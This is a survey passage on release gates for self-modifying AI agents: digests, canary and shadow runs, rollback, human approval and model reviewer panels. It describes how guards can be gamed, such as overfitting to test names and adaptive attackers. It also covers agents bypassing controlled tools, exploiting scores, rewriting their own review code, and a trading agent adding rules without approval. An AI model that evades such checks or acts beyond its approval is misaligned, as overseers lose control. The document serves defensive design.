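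No published study seems to have tested hostile tool rewrites against a static check, a sandbox and a no-regression test gate together, so claims about how well the three work in combination still rest on argument. Mukherjee and Tanjim probably have the closest design, in which candidates must pass a static check, a trial run and a scored evaluation. Their gate requires a higher combined score rather than a larger pass set, so a gain in one place can offset a loss elsewhere. Their rejection figures also describe proposals from an agent that was trying to improve a harness, so they don't give a rate of missed harm.

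### The trouble with the designers' own list

If the gate's designers wrote the harmful candidates for such a study, stopping all of them would be little evidence that the gate stops others. The 7% limit for 40 candidates assumes that they are a random sample of the harmful candidates the gate will receive. The designers' list isn't a random sample, because any attack they didn't think of would be missing from both the list and the gate's rules.

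If the list represents a share s of future harmful candidates, then

overall missed harm = s × (misses on the list) + (1 − s) × (misses elsewhere).

If the list covers 60% of harmful proposals (s = 60%) and the guards stop every one of those, they could still miss anywhere from 0 to 40% of all harmful proposals. Nobody knows the real value of s, so a perfect score on the list gives no useful upper limit on how many the guards miss.

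A guard can also score well on a list of test cases by matching details specific to those cases. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which searches automatically for code that protects agents, gives the example of a rule that recognises one particular file or tool name. The rule handles every test case that uses the name, so its score looks like that of a real defence. Similarly, a gate that refused any `parse_amount` containing the exact text of a known bad version would score equally well on a list of such versions.

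Letting the attacker adapt makes the test harder. In *EvoSafeHarness*, an automated attacker could revise each attack after seeing how the agent behaved and what the judge decided. The original attacks succeeded on 10.7% of tasks. The first two revisions gained nothing, but within sixteen attempts the success rate reached 17.9%. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, which is fair given how many attempts the attacker had, but the rate is still two-thirds higher than for the original attacks. Some of the increase may come from repetition alone, but an agent that can keep resubmitting candidates has the same advantage.

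A list of harmful proposals becomes a weaker test of the gate once the designers have used it to make repairs. Philipp's second round of tests shows that the six repairs worked, but not how many similar leaks remain. Pei and colleagues kept 13 of their attacks out of the update process, but acknowledge that they weakened this separation by using the same cases while exploring designs.

Better evidence comes from attacks written by people who haven't read the policy, with some kinds withheld until the gate is final. Each attack that gets through can become a permanent test, much as *Infinity Machine* replays the exploits its auditing agent finds. For `parse_amount`, the most useful contributor might be someone from accounts, who has seen many invoices with two sums on them.

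## From admission to use: versions, human approval and undoing a release

After a candidate passes every guard but before it reads its first real invoice, someone could alter its file, a library it depends on could change, or the controller could start it with more access than it had in the sandbox. The test results would then no longer describe the program in use.

### Running the code that was tested

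A digest, or fingerprint of the code, prevents most of these mix-ups. The gate computes the digest of the file it tests, and the controller installs a file only if its digest matches.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, repeat the comparison every time an agent calls a tool. Their system gives each tool a certificate that records:

- digests of its bytecode (the instructions Python executes), its syntax tree and its dependencies
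- the places from which it may import modules
- the environment settings it may read
- the kinds of side effect it declares
- the publisher's cryptographic signature

If a digest no longer matches, the system cancels the call before the tool reads its input. The aim is to stop a "rug pull", in which a harmless tool turns malicious after people install it.

The overlap between the digests is useful because one can detect a change that another misses. Python stores a function's text constants apart from its bytecode instructions, which refer to them only by position. Changing the decimal mark in `parse_amount` from a full stop to a comma could therefore leave the bytecode digest the same, but the syntax tree digest should change. The dependency digest covers library updates that change how the tool behaves without changing its file. The paper's benchmark scores all the guards together, so it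 doesn't show how much the certificate adds.

The release record should also include the sandbox limits, and the controller should apply limits to every program the agent starts, including unregistered ones. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a helper function to send emails directly, bypassing the email tool that its owners control.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent has modified itself, the identity and scope that somebody approved no longer describe the running agent. Granting access to one version, identified by its digest, is safer because a rewrite then has no access until it passes the gate.

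### Releasing in stages

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, puts a trial between passing the tests and full release. In this "canary" stage, the candidate handles a limited amount of real work while the incumbent does the rest. For `parse_amount`, the whole release could go like this:

1. The controller stores the candidate under a new version number, with its digest, limits and test results, and keeps the incumbent ready to run.
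2. Both versions read every invoice for a few days, but the agent receives only the incumbent's answers. The log records each disagreement.
3. The candidate answers 1% of calls for real.
4. The controller watches signals that the team chose beforehand, such as crashes, blocked connections and corrections by the accounts department.
5. If the signals stay within their limits, the candidate's share rises to 10% and then to 100%. Otherwise every call goes back to the incumbent.

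Step 2, known as shadow running, suits a tool that only returns a value. Suppose a company receives 2,000 invoices a day and the candidate introduces an error on one in 200. The candidate must process about 600 invoices for a 95% chance that the error appears at least once. A canary handling 1% of invoices would take 30 days to process that many, while shadow running would take less than a day.

Shadow running can also catch the fault that passed every guard in the last section, the missing precaution for invoices with two sums. On a real invoice of this kind, only the candidate returns a number, and the difference appears in the log. Shadow running does not reveal errors that both versions make.

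For agents that change records or trigger outside work, Lonkar suggests a shadow mode or approval of each action before any live trial. A tool that makes payments can't run in shadow mode unless someone disables the payment step, because it would make each payment twice.

The candidate must not change during the canary stage, because any new version would be untested. Someone needs clear authority to stop the trial. If the team checks the signals repeatedly, it needs fixed limits or an anytime-valid test, for the same reason the gate does.

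Lonkar has not tried this procedure on a real agent, but one of the paper's simulations shows why good test results may not be enough. The simulated gate used an evaluator that overrated candidates, and a separate sample to estimate and correct that bias. With a representative sample, the gate accepted no harmful candidates in 3,000 simulated series. When the sample greatly understated the bias, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in every series. A canary stage gives the team a chance to notice such a mistake before everyone depends on the candidate.

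Monitoring has to continue after full release because a trial of only the latest change could miss a slow decline like the one in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*.

### When the old code does not bring back the old state

Because `parse_amount` stores nothing, restoring its old file fully restores the tool. But if a faulty version ran for three days and read £1,200 as 1.2, the wrong sums are still in the budget. If each entry records which version produced it, the team can find the faulty version's entries and run the restored version on the same invoices. A payment that has already gone out needs a compensating action, such as asking for the money back.

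The error can also persist in the agent's memory. During those three days, the agent may have noted that a certain supplier is very cheap, and the rollback will not remove that note. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls this the ratchet problem: reverting a file becomes less effective as its consequences spread, so slow oversight is a risk.

A full rollback may therefore need more than the old source file. Lonkar lists the earlier settings, compatible tool versions, routing and any steps to convert stored data back, and recommends testing the whole recovery in advance. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends versioning every part of an agent that can evolve, including prompts and memory items. Otherwise, a restored `parse_amount` could be used with a prompt that still describes it as able to read sums in brackets.

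*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) undoes a release by republishing an old policy under a new version number and then revoking the permissions issued under the faulty version. The old policy needs a new number because the systems reject anything below a minimum version number, and lowering that minimum to readmit the policy would also readmit revoked permissions.

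A rollback should be quick, and *Ouroboros* exempts it from review when it restores a version that reviewers have already approved. But the old version may contain a security flaw that the new one fixed, so the controller should keep a list of versions it must not restore.

### Testing the undo before the release

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) admit a change only if it can be undone. In their simulated harness, a model proposes a change, a list of what to record beforehand and a program that reverses the change. If the change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the system has to record the 30 to restore it later. If there was no limit before, undoing the change means deleting the new setting.

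The system applies and undoes each change from many starting states and compares each result with the starting state. An undo program has to work in all ten development states and in at least 19 of the 20 hidden states in each of two groups.

The researchers gave the open model gpt-oss-120b 600 tasks, with one attempt at each:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The change did its job and the undo worked | 281 |
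| The change did its job but the undo failed | 197 |
| The change did not do its job | 122 |

About 41% of the useful changes therefore came with an undo program that didn't work. The researchers kept those 197 changes as they were and let the model revise only the undo program, up to four times. The model repaired none of the undo programs when given any of four standard kinds of feedback, but repaired six when it started afresh without feedback.

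Most of the failures had a simple cause. The commands available for undo programs covered settings, prompts, tools and routing, but not files, network connections or the order in which components run. A separate program with privileged information could write a working undo for only 48 of the 197 changes with the basic commands, but for 191 with a richer set. The researchers then varied both the commands and the feedback:

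| Commands | Feedback | Repaired, of the 48 that basic commands can undo | Repaired, of the 143 that need richer commands | Repaired, of all 197 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Type of fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | Exact differences left after the undo | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Richer | Type of fault | 38 | 142 | 180 |
| Richer | Exact differences left after the undo | 34 | 133 | 167 |

More retries can't help if the model lacks the command it needs. Once the richer commands were available, detailed feedback slightly lowered one model's success rate but not a second model's, so the effect may not be general.

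Feedback on the type of fault looked much more effective in an earlier test, where it repaired 114 of 120 undo programs that the researchers had broken on purpose. But 180 of the 197 natural failures fell outside the fault categories used in that test, because a list of faults that designers write themselves can miss those that occur naturally.

A release gate probably does not need generated undo programs. On 300 further tasks, Sah and colleagues made a change, then a second legitimate change, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a snapshot of the whole state always failed because it also erased the second change. Restoring only the values that the first change had affected worked in all 300 cases when the second change was elsewhere, compared with 243 for EvoUndo. When both changes affected the same part of the harness, the figures were 159 and 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where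 restoring those values failed.

Saving the affected values is therefore the better default when the controller can restore them directly. Generated undo programs might be useful for things the controller can't save and restore, such as a live connection, but the comparison doesn't show an advantage there. The simulation also leaves out outside services, so it doesn't show how to recover a payment.

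### Which releases need a person

Even a well-tested rollback may come too late, so some releases should wait for a person. Four kinds of candidate stand out:

- **It asks for wider permissions.** Tests may show that a tool uses its access correctly, but not whether its users want it to have that access.
- **It needs a looser rule.** The rule may exist because of a risk that no test covers.
- **It changes the gate.** A gate's approval is no evidence that a change to that same gate is sound.
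- **Its gain is too large to be plausible.** The candidate may have exploited the scoring, which is why *Infinity Machine* holds such changes for review.

Lonkar would also consider requiring human approval for changes to sensitive data access or financial work. The system should assign the risk level before it evaluates the candidate, so that a high score can't justify less scrutiny.

The gate can detect the first three kinds automatically by comparing permissions, rules and files. "Too large" needs a threshold, which a team could base on past releases. If accepted changes usually raise an agent's score by 1 to 5 points, a gain of 30 deserves review. `parse_amount` fails only two tests, so fixing both is unremarkable. A gap between visible and held-out results is a better warning there.

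### Tighten alone, loosen with approval

In Soni's system, an agent may tighten its policy alone but needs a person to loosen it. In one demonstration, the system notified a person whenever an action's risk score passed 0.80. After some near misses, the system proposed lowering the threshold to 0.59, and the change took effect automatically once it passed the checks.

The system works out the direction of a change for itself and ignores what the agent claims. For a rule about permitted actions, the comparison is simple:

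allowed(new policy) ⊆ allowed(old policy)

A change to a tool's allow-list is a tightening if it allows nothing new. For `parse_amount`, removing `decimal` from the list is a tightening, and adding it is a loosening. Replacing `re` with `decimal` does both, so a person must approve it.

The agent must also predict the effect of its change on recorded cases, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong. The proposal format can't express a change to the evaluation programs, so the agent can't propose one.

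The case for the rule is that an agent left alone can only become more cautious. But more caution can also cause problems. A lower notification threshold sends people more notifications, which they may stop reading, and an attacker might stage near misses until the agent refuses legitimate work. The AAM/5C model has a sensible compromise. Two people must sign a loosening before it takes effect. A tightening takes effect at once and goes through the ordinary approval process afterwards, and the operators track how it affects availability.

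The rule also depends on everyone agreeing which direction is safer. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent that revised its own strategies 56 times without prior approval. Four of its edits moved a stop (the price at which it sells to limit a loss) closer to the market price, and five moved one further away. A closer stop limits the loss on each trade but triggers a sale more readily during a brief dip, so neither direction is clearly safer.

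Tests are another exception. A person must approve each new test, even though adding one seems to make the release checks stricter, because a wrong test can do lasting harm.

### Model reviewers in a live system

*Ouroboros* relies mainly on language models to review the agent's changes to its own code. Mechanical checks come first, and as in Wahi's system, a model's approval can't replace them. The system then fingerprints the proposed change, sends it to a panel of models and checks the fingerprint again before saving the change. It aborts if anything has changed during the review. An incomplete panel can't approve a change.

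The owner can add a reviewer that reads the whole codebase, but a cheaper mode skips it. The spending limit and the emergency stop are outside the agent, and a supervisor program handles the stop command before the agent receives it.

The longest publicly documented deployment, an agent called Hope, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself and saved 1,085 changes. The reviewers had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempts. This rate doesn't show how many bad changes they missed, because nobody had tested them with deliberately bad ones.

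The paper warns that model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, three reviewers together miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But if no reviewer can recognise a particular 10% of harmful changes, at least 10% get through however many reviewers the panel has. Using models from different companies may help, but they could still have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

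Edits to the review process need particular care. For example, Hope's in-depth reviews of itself kept failing because they included too much text, so the agent rewrote the code that selects which files to include. The repair seems reasonable, but a reviewer can't find problems in files that the new code leaves out. Under the criteria above, a person should approve a change like that.

### What human attention is for

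People can't review everything either. Hope averages more than nine attempts a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take someone over an hour and a half. People also pay less attention when requests are frequent, as Claude Code's users did. If the criteria for human approval selected one change in twenty, Hope's owner would see about one every two days and could read it properly.

Reviewing changes after they take effect also saves time, but it leaves bad changes active until someone removes them. The trading agent in *AllPath* added 19 rules without prior approval, and its operator later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. In the largest case, the agent added the same rule to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed all four copies on 8 September. The paper notes that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, but any bad rule could have affected trades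 for about a week. That delay is hard to justify for a tool that moves money, though it may be acceptable for one that sorts notes.

An approver also needs to see the right information. Hegelich and colleagues warn that hidden Unicode characters can make code look different from what the computer runs, so the gate should reject such characters before anyone reads the code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats approval as another step that can fail, and raises the question of when it should happen and what information it should be based on.

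For `parse_amount`, the most useful information may be the list of disagreements from the shadow run. Some come from continental invoices that the candidate now reads correctly, and others from invoices with two sums, where the incumbent was right to return nothing. The log records both kinds as differences between the versions, but someone from accounts can tell which are improvements.
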